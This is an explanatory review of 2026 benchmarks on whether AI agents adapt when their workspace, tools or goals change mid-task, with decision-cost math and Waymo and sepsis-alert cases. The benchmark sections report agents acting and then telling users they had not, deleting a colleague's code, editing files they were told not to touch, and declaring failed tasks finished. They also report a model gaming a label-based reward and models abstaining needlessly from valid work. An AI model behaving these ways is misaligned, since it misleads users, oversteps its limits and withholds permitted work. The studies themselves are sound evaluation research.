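Reading the code is often not enough to identify a flaky test. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) found that language models without special training struggled to identify flaky tests from test code alone, partly because the cause can lie in the code under test. Some systems run the tests instead. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) describes one that ran each generated test five times before showing it to developers. A test that fails 10% of the time has only a 41% chance of failing at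 least once in five runs. *FlakyGuard* (2025), a system that repairs flaky tests at Uber, lets a language model try up to 18 times to fix each one.

A coding agent can also restore the old code and run the failed test there, which most tool users can't do. If the test fails by chance 30% of the time, ten runs on the old code have a 97% chance of showing at least one failure. If it fails by chance 2% of the time, all ten runs will probably pass, but a chance failure after the edit was also much less likely.

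## Do agents adapt when their workspace or task changes during the work?

Other people and programs can change an agent's workspace while it works. A colleague may edit a file that a coding agent has already read, or the user may ask for something different halfway through. In tests from 2026, language-model agents succeeded much less often when such changes occurred, and they often failed even after seeing evidence of the change.

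### The same job with and without a change

In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 17 coding agents on 120 scenarios. Each scenario is a repair task from a public code repository, with one change that happens while the agent is working. The changes fall into 12 families, with ten scenarios for each. Every change matters to the task, so an agent that ignores it can fail, but the task can still be completed.

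Each test has four steps:

1. The agent works on the task for a set number of actions.
2. The researchers save its files, tools and history.
3. They restart the agent twice from this saved state, once with the change and once without it.
4. They check each continuation against the requirements that apply when it ends.

They repeated this at nine points in every scenario, from early to late.

An agent that fails after a change might have failed anyway, so SWE-Shift pairs continuations that have the same past. Comparing separate runs would not show whether the change caused the failure, because one agent might have found the bug before the change and the other might not.

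| Agent | Success without change | Success with change | Paired success | Share of no-change successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.35% | 24.79% | 20.34% | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.01% | 18.33% | 16.88% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.76% | 16.09% | 14.78% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.22% | 12.56% | 11.30% | 24% |
| Kimi-K3 | 31.41% | 12.09% | 8.20% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.37% | 10.29% | 8.83% | 29% |

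Paired success means that both continuations succeeded or, rarely, that the agent finished before the change was due. All 17 agents did worse with the change than without it.

Paired runs can still differ by chance, because a model can act differently each time it starts from the same state. But chance cannot explain a loss this large. If GPT-6 Astra had run the unchanged continuation a second time, it would have repeated at least 67% of its successes on average, but it kept only 30% of them after a change.

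The size of the loss depended on what changed. When a user added code in the area where the agent was working, Kimi-K3 reached 63.5% paired success and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 60.8%. When a colleague changed code that the agent's own code relied on only indirectly, GPT-6 Astra reached 57.3%. But all 17 agents scored zero in two families:

- **Tools and sessions.** A tool's interface, permissions or login session changes, so earlier ways of calling it no longer work.
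- **Stale evidence.** A result describes an earlier state, and the agent must get a current one before it accepts the work as finished.

These zeros could come from difficult tasks rather than mishandled changes, because paired success also requires the agent to succeed without the change. Huang and colleagues published detailed records of 24 scenarios with GPT-5.6 Sol, two from each family. In both tool-and-session scenarios and both stale-evidence scenarios, the agent also failed without the change. Kimi-K3's 63.5% is twice its average success without any change, so the underlying tasks clearly differ in difficulty between families.

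### A failure need not mean a missed change

A continuation succeeds only if it passes every check that applies. After a change, the checks cover much more than the original tests. The agent must preserve other people's valid work, follow the current requirements and avoid forbidden side effects. It must also look at the new state before its first edit and after its last one. Some of these checks apply only after a change, so part of the drop in success comes from a stricter standard.

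In most of the runs that GPT-5.6 Sol failed after the code, tools or goals changed, it passed the check for looking at the new state before editing. In one run, a colleague added a function that controls when the program may combine two database operations. The agent clearly noticed the function, since it used it at first, but it then deleted the function while fixing the original problem. All 39 original tests passed, but the run failed because the colleague's function was gone.

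In a stale-evidence run, the agent switched its evidence source back to the current version but never fetched the evidence again. In another run, a new rule about Unicode text had become available, but the agent finished without querying the current requirements and missed the change. Any permitted look at the new state satisfies the check for a fresh look, so passing it is weak evidence of understanding.

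In a further experiment with five agents, the researchers first notified the agents of the change, then also gave them a fresh view of the workspace, and finally also removed all dialogue from before the change. The three steps together raised paired success by 6 to 9 percentage points, to between 11% and 18%. Removing the old dialogue gave the largest gain in four of the five agents. This is close to the test that Run and Ding proposed for outdated context. The result suggests that old records kept influencing decisions even when the agent had current information, although removing them also shortened the agent's input, which may have helped for other reasons.

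Raising the budget from 4 million to 16 million tokens per continuation added less than 0.3 points and did not solve the problem.

Later changes were harder for the strongest agents. GPT-6 Astra's paired success was 20 points lower for the last three change positions than for the first three, and Claude Fable 5.1's was 15 points lower. Some weaker agents did slightly better with late changes. The position of a change affects several things at once, including how much the agent has built and how much work remains, so these results do not show that a long history alone makes adapting harder.

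### Breaking an assumption behind a successful run

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, examined where adaptation breaks down. They studied agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. Their system, AGNI, takes an ordinary task and breaks something that successful runs had taken for granted:

1. GPT-5.5 tries the task eight times, and AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
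2. GPT-5.5 then lists the assumptions behind the attempts that the instructions do not guarantee, such as being able to write to a certain folder.
3. It designs and builds a change that makes one of these assumptions false, while the instructions and the standard of success stay the same.
4. AGNI keeps the altered task only if the original reference solution now fails, an adapted solution works, and GPT-5.5 succeeds at least once in eight new attempts.
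5. A final check confirms that the successful attempts really adapted to the change and that no attempt tried to cheat.

In one task, the agent must count the log file lines that contain words such as "ERROR". In the altered version, the files store the same text in a different encoding, so an ordinary search finds nothing. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zero counts as suspect, inspected the raw bytes and decoded the files correctly. In another, GPT-5.5 also treated the zeros as suspect, but it repeated the search and reported them anyway.

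Singh and colleagues tested seven models on pairs of normal and altered tasks from three collections. The first three columns of numbers below cover the 140 pairs from Endless Terminals, and the last two give the losses on TB-Lite (118 pairs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (87 pairs). All losses are in percentage points.

| Model | Normal tasks | Altered tasks | Loss | Loss, TB-Lite | Loss, Terminal-Bench 2 |
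|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 21.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 25.5 | 29.3 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 25.3 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 20.8 | 12.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 35.1 | 14.7 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 31.7 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 22.1 | 14.3 |

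Skill at normal tasks did not reliably predict adaptation. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 5 points on the normal tasks from Endless Terminals but fell 12 points behind on the altered ones. A small drop can simply reflect a low score on the normal tasks. Mistral-Large-3, for example, solved only 21% of the normal tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.

The comparison may favour GPT-5.5, since AGNI kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 could solve. On the other hand, the changes targeted GPT-5.5's methods. The changes were relevant to the other models too, since those models used the altered part of the environment in at least 90% of runs.

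AGNI alters the environment before the run begins, so the agent never sees the old version. The change contradicts what the model learned to expect in training, but not anything the agent observed earlier in the run. SWE-Shift also requires an agent to stop relying on observations that were correct when it made them.

### Noticing, diagnosing and revising

Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label how far each run got in dealing with the change. An agent *notices* a change when it treats the evidence as unexpected. It *diagnoses* the change when it identifies what is different well enough to respond. It *revises* its strategy when it adopts a method that gets past the obstacle. Two models noticed the changes equally often but differed greatly afterwards:

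| Share of altered-task runs | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed something unexpected | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the change | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

Grok-4.20 repeated a failed method at least once in 41% of its runs, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5. After repeating a failed method, Grok-4.20 did so again at the next step 45% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5. Some models also declared the task finished straight after a failed or partial step. Mistral-Large-3 did this in 31% of runs.

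Agents completed more tasks when they diagnosed the change before revising their strategy. Grok-4.20 completed 64% of tasks when it diagnosed the change first, but only 20% when it revised without a diagnosis. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 96% and 68%. This may overstate the value of diagnosis, because changes that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to fix. The model that labelled the runs also had access to their outcomes, which may have influenced its labels.

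In another version of the test, the instructions stated exactly what had changed but did not suggest a solution. On the Endless Terminals tasks, this recovered an average of 71.7% of the drop in success, with individual models ranging from 59.2% to 82.1%. Since agents often noticed that something was wrong without being told, much of the benefit probably came from telling them what it was. Knowing about the change also let agents plan for it from the start, so they didn't have to abandon a failing method. The rest of the drop reflects how hard it is to cope with a change even when the agent knows about it.

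*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar gap between evidence and action in agents that had made errors during long tasks. In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief or action before the error produced a visible symptom. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of these runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. When agents did replan, they typically changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the same problem returned in another form.

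Noticing the change was a bigger obstacle in those runs than in AGNI's tasks, perhaps because many of AGNI's changes cause an error message or an obviously strange result. *AgentPerturb* (2026) also examined 30 tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed with the original inputs but failed after researchers altered them. The agent rarely questioned the altered information and often passed errors on without checking them.

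### Training agents to adapt

Practice on normal tasks makes an agent more capable without making it much better at adapting. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, by reinforcement learning on 8,000 tasks. In some versions, they replaced half of the normal tasks with altered ones. The results on new tasks from Endless Terminals were:

| Training | Normal tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
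| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Normal tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Half altered, based on different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| Half altered, with both versions of each task | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| Both versions, plus a stated purpose for each command | 64.3% | 37.9% |

For the last row, the model had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying before running it. The gains carried over only weakly to TB-Lite, where training on both versions raised success on altered tasks from 2.7% to 5.0%.

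Rewarding the labels directly worked less well. One scheme gave the model extra reward if it labelled a failure for diagnosis or revision and then tried new fixes. The model then diagnosed or revised soon after 88% of failures, up from 32%, but the share of commands that failed rose from 17% to 41%, and success on altered tasks fell to 25.1%. The reward depended on the labels and commands, so the model could earn it without diagnosing anything correctly. With two other schemes, success on altered tasks was at most 38.8%, barely above the 37.9% without them.

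### Mistaking a new rule for a glitch

*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated services such as flight booking and medical deliveries. In each of the 227 tasks, a certain time, place or state triggers a change that disrupts the original plan. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.39% of the tasks, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 34.51%. Claude completed 42% of the easy tasks and 24% of the hard ones. All four models that were tested both with and without the changes did better without them.

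Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and identified three recurring types of failure, but they do not report how often each occurred. The first is acting on an outdated state, where the agent sticks to its old plan and repeats the same calls instead of checking what is true now. In their example, an agent looked for a farm's irrigation schedule and learned that it did not exist. The agent then guessed more than 20 other names for the schedule, when it should have considered creating one. This agent's belief that a schedule existed was unfounded from the start, rather than outdated, because it had never seen one.

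An agent can also misdiagnose the change. In one case, an agent was booking a flight from Shanghai to Paris through Amsterdam when a new transit visa rule took effect. The booking system rejected the passenger as ineligible for the route. The agent took this for a formatting error and tried again with different versions of the passenger and flight numbers. It then suspected a temporary fault and checked whether the flight still had seats. When it found seats, it treated them as confirmation and tried the same booking again. Finally, it chose a route through Frankfurt, where the same rule applied.

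The seat check could reveal little about whether a glitch or a new rule caused the rejection, because the flight would probably have had seats either way. The word "ineligible" was much better evidence, because a rule about passengers would produce it and a temporary fault probably would not. Looking up the transit rules would have tested the two explanations directly.

Agents also fail by not checking the result after they adapt. One agent had to deliver 500 vaccine doses when the main warehouse's cooling system broke down. It found another warehouse and sent the 320 doses available there, then declared the task complete even though a third warehouse had 200 more.

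Hui and colleagues used these findings to improve training examples for a 4-billion-parameter model. They had a language model edit successful runs to remove blind retries and add checks of the current state and final result. Training on the edited runs raised the small model's score from 10.6% to 25.1%. Training on the unedited runs raised it to 23.1%, but that model needed about twice as many tool calls. Further training by reinforcement learning raised the score to 27.2%.

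### When the goal changes

Users often announce a change of goal, so the agent has less to infer. If a user who wanted the newest papers now asks for the most cited ones, the agent can be almost certain that the task has changed. It still has to work out which earlier instructions and results remain valid.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) treats a user's change of goal as a separate cause of failed plans. It argues that an agent's ability to adapt depends mainly on whether it can reverse its earlier actions. For example, an agent can easily repeat a search with new criteria, but it cannot take back a sent email.

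SWE-Shift has three families that concern goals, although the goal changes in only one of them:

| Family | What happens | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A requirement that already applied becomes visible | Meet it while pursuing the same goal |
| Corrective feedback | New evidence corrects an earlier belief or piece of work | Apply the correction and keep it |
| Goal revision | An authorised update changes the goal | Follow the new goal and any old requirements still in force |

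Only goal revision is a regime change, because it changes the task itself. Disclosure and corrective feedback give the agent more information about the same task, so the agent should revise its understanding of the whole task, including the work it has already done.

Thirteen of the 17 agents scored zero on disclosure, while Claude Fable 5.1 reached 16.2% paired success and GPT-6 Astra 14.9%.

In the published runs on corrective feedback, GPT-5.6 Sol again failed after noticing new information. It succeeded in both scenarios when it received no feedback, but failed in both after reading the feedback. In one scenario, a reviewer asked for a software library to appear at a particular place in a list. The agent put it there, but also edited a test file that it was not supposed to touch.

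In a goal-revision scenario, the original task was to turn off a check for duplicate code when a certain setting was zero. The revised goal also required the program not to read the files in that case. The agent made the program skip the reading, but the program still compared the code. The agent had therefore identified the new goal but only partly implemented it. It also failed the original version of this task, so the revision may not have caused the failure.

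Other benchmarks test what agents do with earlier instructions. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) gives agents requests that the user later replaces or withdraws. It includes a withdrawn request only if obeying it would change the grade. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), users interrupt long web tasks to add to, revise or retract their requests. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) keeps earlier requirements in force as new ones arrive. An agent that discarded all earlier instructions after every message would avoid obeying withdrawn requests, but it would fail when earlier requirements still applied.

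### Few tests measure false alarms

Most of these tests measure missed changes well but false alarms poorly. SWE-Shift includes only changes that matter, and its unchanged continuations add no events that merely look like changes. An agent that treated every surprise as a change and inspected its whole workspace again would use more tokens but lose little else.

A third continuation from the same saved state could test for false alarms. A working tool could fail once by chance, or a colleague could edit an unrelated file, and the agent should keep its plan. SWE-Touch, another coding benchmark that Huang and colleagues describe, partly does this by comparing helpful edits with edits that conflict with the task.

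Even studies of why agents fail may not separate noise from change. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) puts random disturbances and undetected changes in a single category. Its examples include a robot whose gripper fails at random and a database whose columns have been renamed. The robot should check where the block it was handling is now and try again. The database agent needs to look up the new names before querying again. A count of failures that combines the two cannot show whether agents mistake noise for change or change for noise.

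Some results give indirect evidence about false alarms. In AGNI, training on altered tasks left success on normal tasks about the same or slightly higher, so learning to expect changes did no noticeable harm when nothing had changed. STT-Arena includes 30 impossible tasks in which the agent should report that it cannot succeed. An agent that always gave up would pass all 30 but score only 13% overall, so the overall score penalises giving up needlessly but does not distinguish it from other failures.

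A more direct approach is to count how often an agent changes its plan. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) studied an agent that works with a partner and replans when the partner's behaviour contradicts its expectations. The agent earned about as much reward as agents that replanned on a fixed schedule or after certain events, but it replanned far less often.

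Real changes are also rarer in ordinary work than in these tests, so false alarms matter more. Suppose an agent detects 90% of real changes and raises a false alarm in 10% of runs where nothing changes. If half of all runs contain a change, as in SWE-Shift's pairs, 90% of its alarms are correct. If only one run in 100 contains a change, about 8% of its alarms are correct.

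## When should an agent carry on, check or stop?

Whether an agent should carry on, check or stop depends on how likely it is that something has changed, how bad each mistake would be, and whether the agent can find out more before it acts. For example, if there is a 20% chance that its search service has broken, an agent might reasonably keep browsing papers but hold back a report to a thousand customers.

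### Weighing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability of a change, H the cost of halting needlessly and C the cost of carrying on after a change. Halting is a mistake only if nothing has changed, so its expected cost is (1 − p)H. Carrying on is a mistake only if something has changed, so its expected cost is pC. The agent should stop when pC is larger than (1 − p)H, which is the same as

p > H / (H + C)

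The threshold is 10% when H = 1 and C = 9, and 90% when those values are swapped. When H and C are equal, it is 50%, the cut-off in Yu and Dayan's model.

The table uses H = 1 and C = 9 for the service that fails 10% of calls when working normally and 90% when broken. The probabilities come from the change-point calculation.

| Failures in a row | Probability that the service has broken | Expected cost of carrying on | Expected cost of stopping |
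|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 48% | 4.3 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 89% | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 99% | 8.9 | 0.01 |

The agent should carry on after one failure and stop after two. If the penalties were reversed, it should wait for a fourth failure, because 89% is just below the threshold.

C also depends on how soon the agent can reconsider. If it can decide again after the next call, carrying on risks only the harm from that call. If C is 0.1 for a wasted search, the threshold rises to 91%. But if the next call sends the report to customers, C includes all the harm from sending it.

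Handing over to a person costs labour even when the agent is right to do it, and *Act or Escalate?* (2026) includes this cost. Under its rule, an agent should hand over when its chance of being right is below 1 − (labour cost / error cost). With a labour cost of 1 and an error cost of 9, the agent should hand over when its chance of error exceeds 11%, slightly above the 10% in the simpler rule. The paper proves that only one threshold minimises the expected cost.

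### When a check is worth its price

Suppose the agent can find out for certain whether the service has broken, perhaps from the provider's status page, and that checking incurs a loss of k. An agent that checks makes no mistake, so its total loss is k. At a 48% probability of change, its best option without checking is to stop, which has an expected loss of 0.52. Checking is therefore better when k is below about 0.52.

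In general, the agent should check when p is between k/C and 1 − k/H. This range is about 1% to 90% when k is 0.1, and about 6% to 50% when k is 0.5. When k is 0.9, the range shrinks to a single point, the 10% threshold. A check is therefore most valuable at the threshold, where the two mistakes have equal expected losses, and not at 50%, where the agent is least sure what has happened.

Most real checks are less conclusive. If the probability of a broken service is again 48%, a harmless test call is worth only about 0.04. If the call fails, the agent stops, as it would have anyway. If it succeeds, the probability falls to about 9%, barely low enough to justify carrying on. Two test calls together are worth about 0.38, because two successes make a broken service very unlikely.

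Cheap checks also make false alarms less damaging. Take the detector from the end of the last section, which catches 90% of changes and raises a false alarm in 10% of unchanged runs. In 1,000 runs with 10 real changes, it raises 99 false alarms and misses one change. With H = 1 and C = 9, the costs are:

| Response to an alarm | Total cost over 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | 90 |
| Halt | 108 |
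| Check, at a price of 0.1 | 20 |

An agent that halts at every alarm does worse than one with no detector, but checking at each alarm instead avoids most of that loss. If checking takes little effort, the agent can therefore use a more sensitive detector.

Reversible actions help in a similar way. If the agent saves an email as a draft instead of sending it, the harm from a mistake might fall from 9 to 1, which raises the threshold for stopping to 50%. If it saves its progress so that it can resume after a halt, H might fall from 1 to 0.2. This lowers the threshold to about 2%, so the agent stops more readily, but each needless stop does little harm.

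### When the probability is wrong

If the true probability of a change is 48% but the agent estimates 5%, it carries on at an expected loss of 4.3, when stopping would have an expected loss of 0.52. It would also skip a check that adds a loss of 0.5, because it expects to lose only 0.45 by carrying on. The opposite error does less harm with these losses. If the true probability is 5% and the agent estimates 48%, it stops at an expected loss of 0.95 instead of carrying on at 0.45.

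A developer can correct a consistent error in the agent's estimates by moving the threshold for stopping. If the agent always estimates half the true probability of a change, it should stop when its estimate reaches 5% instead of 10%. Moving the threshold doesn't help if the estimates are the same whether or not a change has occurred.

Even accurate estimates are useful only if the agent weighs them against the downsides of its options. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) studied language-model agents that could use extra resources to gather information before acting. Neither prompting nor reinforcement learning alone made them do this optimally, even in simple settings. They balanced resource use and performance better when the researchers gave them explicit estimates of the relevant probabilities, taken from the model's own confidence or a separately trained predictor.

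### Do agents know when not to act?

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both wrongful action and needless stopping, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated workplaces. In one task of each pair, the agent should do the work. The other task differs in a single detail that makes the work impossible, harmful or unjustified, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

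The agent can recognise five of the eight kinds of problem before it uses any tool:

- a missing detail
- an ambiguous instruction
- contradictory requirements
- a high-stakes action without adequate justification
- a missing tool

The other three appear only during the work. An essential tool may keep failing, sources may contradict each other, or the agent may discover a risk, such as a "temporary" folder full of files tagged as critical.

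An agent passes the version with the problem only if it explicitly refuses or asks, without having taken the action. Stopping silently does not count. An agent that always acted or always refused would get no pairs right, and one that chose at random would get at most 25% of pairs right on average.

Across 17 models, the average agent passed 80.6% of the tasks it should have done and 59.1% of those it should have declined. It passed both versions of a pair 45.7% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 effectively tied for first, at 59.5% and 59.4%, but they made different mistakes. Gemini passed 91% of the tasks it should have done and 65% of those it should have declined, while Claude passed 77% and 79%.

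Agents went ahead in about 22% of the runs where they should have declined, including 2.6% in which they acted and then told the user they had not. In another 18%, they did not act but gave the user no clear refusal or question. Counting every failure in these tasks as a harmful action would therefore overstate the harm.

The cost rule implies that an agent should need less evidence to stop when an action is hard to undo. Liu and colleagues found no sign that agents behave this way. Agents refused or asked in 63% of the problem tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email, and in 62% of those that only required a report. The comparison is rough, since a wrong report can also do serious harm. But in one task, three models tried to transfer $5 million from a personal account that held less than $5,000, and the transfers failed only because the balance was too low.

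The researchers also measured separately how well each model distinguished the two versions and how readily it abstained. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 distinguished the versions about equally well, but GPT-5.5 was more inclined to act. DeepSeek V4 Pro was more inclined to act than DeepSeek V3.2 and barely better at distinguishing the versions.

An instruction can change this inclination. The researchers told three models to check that each request was clear, consistent and achievable, and to refuse or ask if it was not:

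| Model | Instruction | Passed when it should act | Wrongly abstained | Passed when it should abstain | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 91.7% | 5.4% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 84.7% | 11.5% | 75.1% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | 86.9% | 7.6% | 43.0% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 87.6% | 9.5% | 67.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 76.1% | 18.8% | 79.0% | 59.1% |
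| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 56.4% | 40.7% | 92.9% | 51.2% |

The instruction lowered Claude's score on pairs, but whether it made Claude worse depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how common problems are. Suppose failing to abstain is nine times as harmful as wrongly abstaining. If half of all tasks contain a problem, as in the benchmark, the instruction cuts the total harm from Claude's mistakes by about half. If only one task in 100 does, the instruction doubles the harm.

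Agents often continued after seeing evidence of a problem, as they did in the tests of changed workspaces. Among failures on problems that appeared only during the work, 74% came after a tool result had revealed the problem, and in another 23% the agent never uncovered it. When an essential tool failed, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 correctly stopped in every pair where they had also completed the normal version. Contradictory sources were the hardest problem, with an average of 28% of pairs correct across all models.

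The benchmark does not test whether agents can tell noise from change, because its tools never fail by chance and every problem is in place before the agent starts. The main results also come from one run per task, so differences of a few points between models mean little. GPT-5.5's result varied across three runs on 16% of the tasks it should have declined.

### Asking for help

Asking for help is a check whose value depends on the helper. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a rule for a model that can pass its task to a more capable one. It should do so when its estimated chance of success is below

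q − γ/L + (remaining steps × κ)/L

Here q is the helper's chance of success, γ the penalty for handing over, L the penalty for a wrong result and κ the penalty for each step the first model would still have to take. With q = 0.95, γ = 1 and L = 9, the threshold at the end of the task is 84%. With ten steps left and κ = 0.05, it is 89%, because handing over early saves more work.

If the helper succeeds only 60% of the time, the threshold at the end falls to 49%. That matters after a regime change, because a helper that relies on the same broken search service may do no better than the agent. The rule also compares handing over now only with finishing alone, and leaves out the option of making one more call before deciding.

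An agent can also ask the user for help. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents ask a question only when the expected benefit of the answer outweighed the burden of interrupting the user. In four settings, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. The requests were incomplete from the start, so the results do not show how well agents recognise that a user's goal has changed.

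An agent may also face actions it cannot safely try even once. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without outside information, no learner can guarantee the right choice.

In one paper, an agent can ask a mentor what to do before it acts. It measures how far the current situation is from the nearest one in which the mentor recommended the action it is considering. If that distance is too large, it asks. Otherwise, it acts alone. The paper proves that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and that it needs help in an ever smaller share of steps.

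That share can shrink very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on requests over T steps grows like T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Leaving out constant factors, the bound for a million steps would be about 32,000 requests with n = 1 and about 530,000 with n = 10.

The proof also assumes that similar situations call for similar actions, that the agent can recognise unfamiliar situations, and that the mentor always gives the same advice in the same situation. Because of the last assumption, the proof doesn't cover a search service that breaks without looking any different. In that case, the agent would keep following old advice.

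Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested how programs ask for help in changed environments in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*. A novice program that had mastered its training tasks faced unfamiliar ones, with an expert available for the first time. At every step, the novice had to decide whether it or the expert should act, and each step the expert took reduced the novice's reward.

The researchers compared 23 ways of learning when to hand over to an expert, in 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and all did much worse than a near-optimal policy trained with access to the test environments and the expert. The researchers attribute this to the simple kinds of policy that the methods could learn. To choose among policies, they simulated a changed environment by pairing a deliberately weakened novice with the fully trained novice, which acted as the expert. This required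 knowing roughly how badly the real novice would do in the new environment, which a working agent may not know.

### When a whole fleet asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send the company a request to confirm that a choice is safe. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a spike in these requests, and some of the resulting delays added to congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights on. As the outage continued, Waymo suspended its service in the area.

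The cars recognised the dark signals and had a rule for them, so they did not mistake the change for noise. The trouble came from checking the signals one at a time when the outages had a common cause. The earlier calculation assumes that a check always causes the same delay, but the delay grows when many agents need checks at once. Suppose staff can answer 100 requests an hour. In a simple queueing model, a request takes about 3 minutes on average when 80 arrive per hour, and 12 minutes when 95 do. When 120 arrive per hour, the backlog grows by 20 requests every hour.

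Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out in an analysis that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first. That is difficult for a system that treats each car independently.

Waymo has responded by giving its cars information about regional outages, so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. A car that has been told about an outage has less reason to check whether one dark signal is unusual. Waymo has not published the number of requests or how many crossings its staff judged unsafe, so the number of needless stops is unknown.

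### Sepsis alerts when the patients changed

The arrival of COVID-19 changed the mix of patients in hospitals that used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns staff about possible sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared its alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case:

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
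|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses said there were too many. This stopped the interruptions, but staff also lost any benefit from the warnings.

Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their results do not show that it mistook COVID-19 for sepsis. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share of patients with alerts only to about 14%. The rest of the increase must have come from more alerts among the patients who were there, and some of those alerts may have been correct. Wong and colleagues note that even correct alerts might have been of limited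 use, because many hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis.

A newer version of the model still produces many alerts. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays and reports an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. The model separated patients with and without sepsis fairly well, but only a small share of its alerts were correct. The paper recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients and find ways to silence unhelpful alerts.

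Another approach is to let the model withhold a prediction. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, built a model that predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis but labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate". This could prevent false alarms when the patient population changes, but staff would still have to assess the indeterminate cases. If an epidemic made many patients unfamiliar to the model at once, those cases could pile up much like the requests from Waymo's cars.
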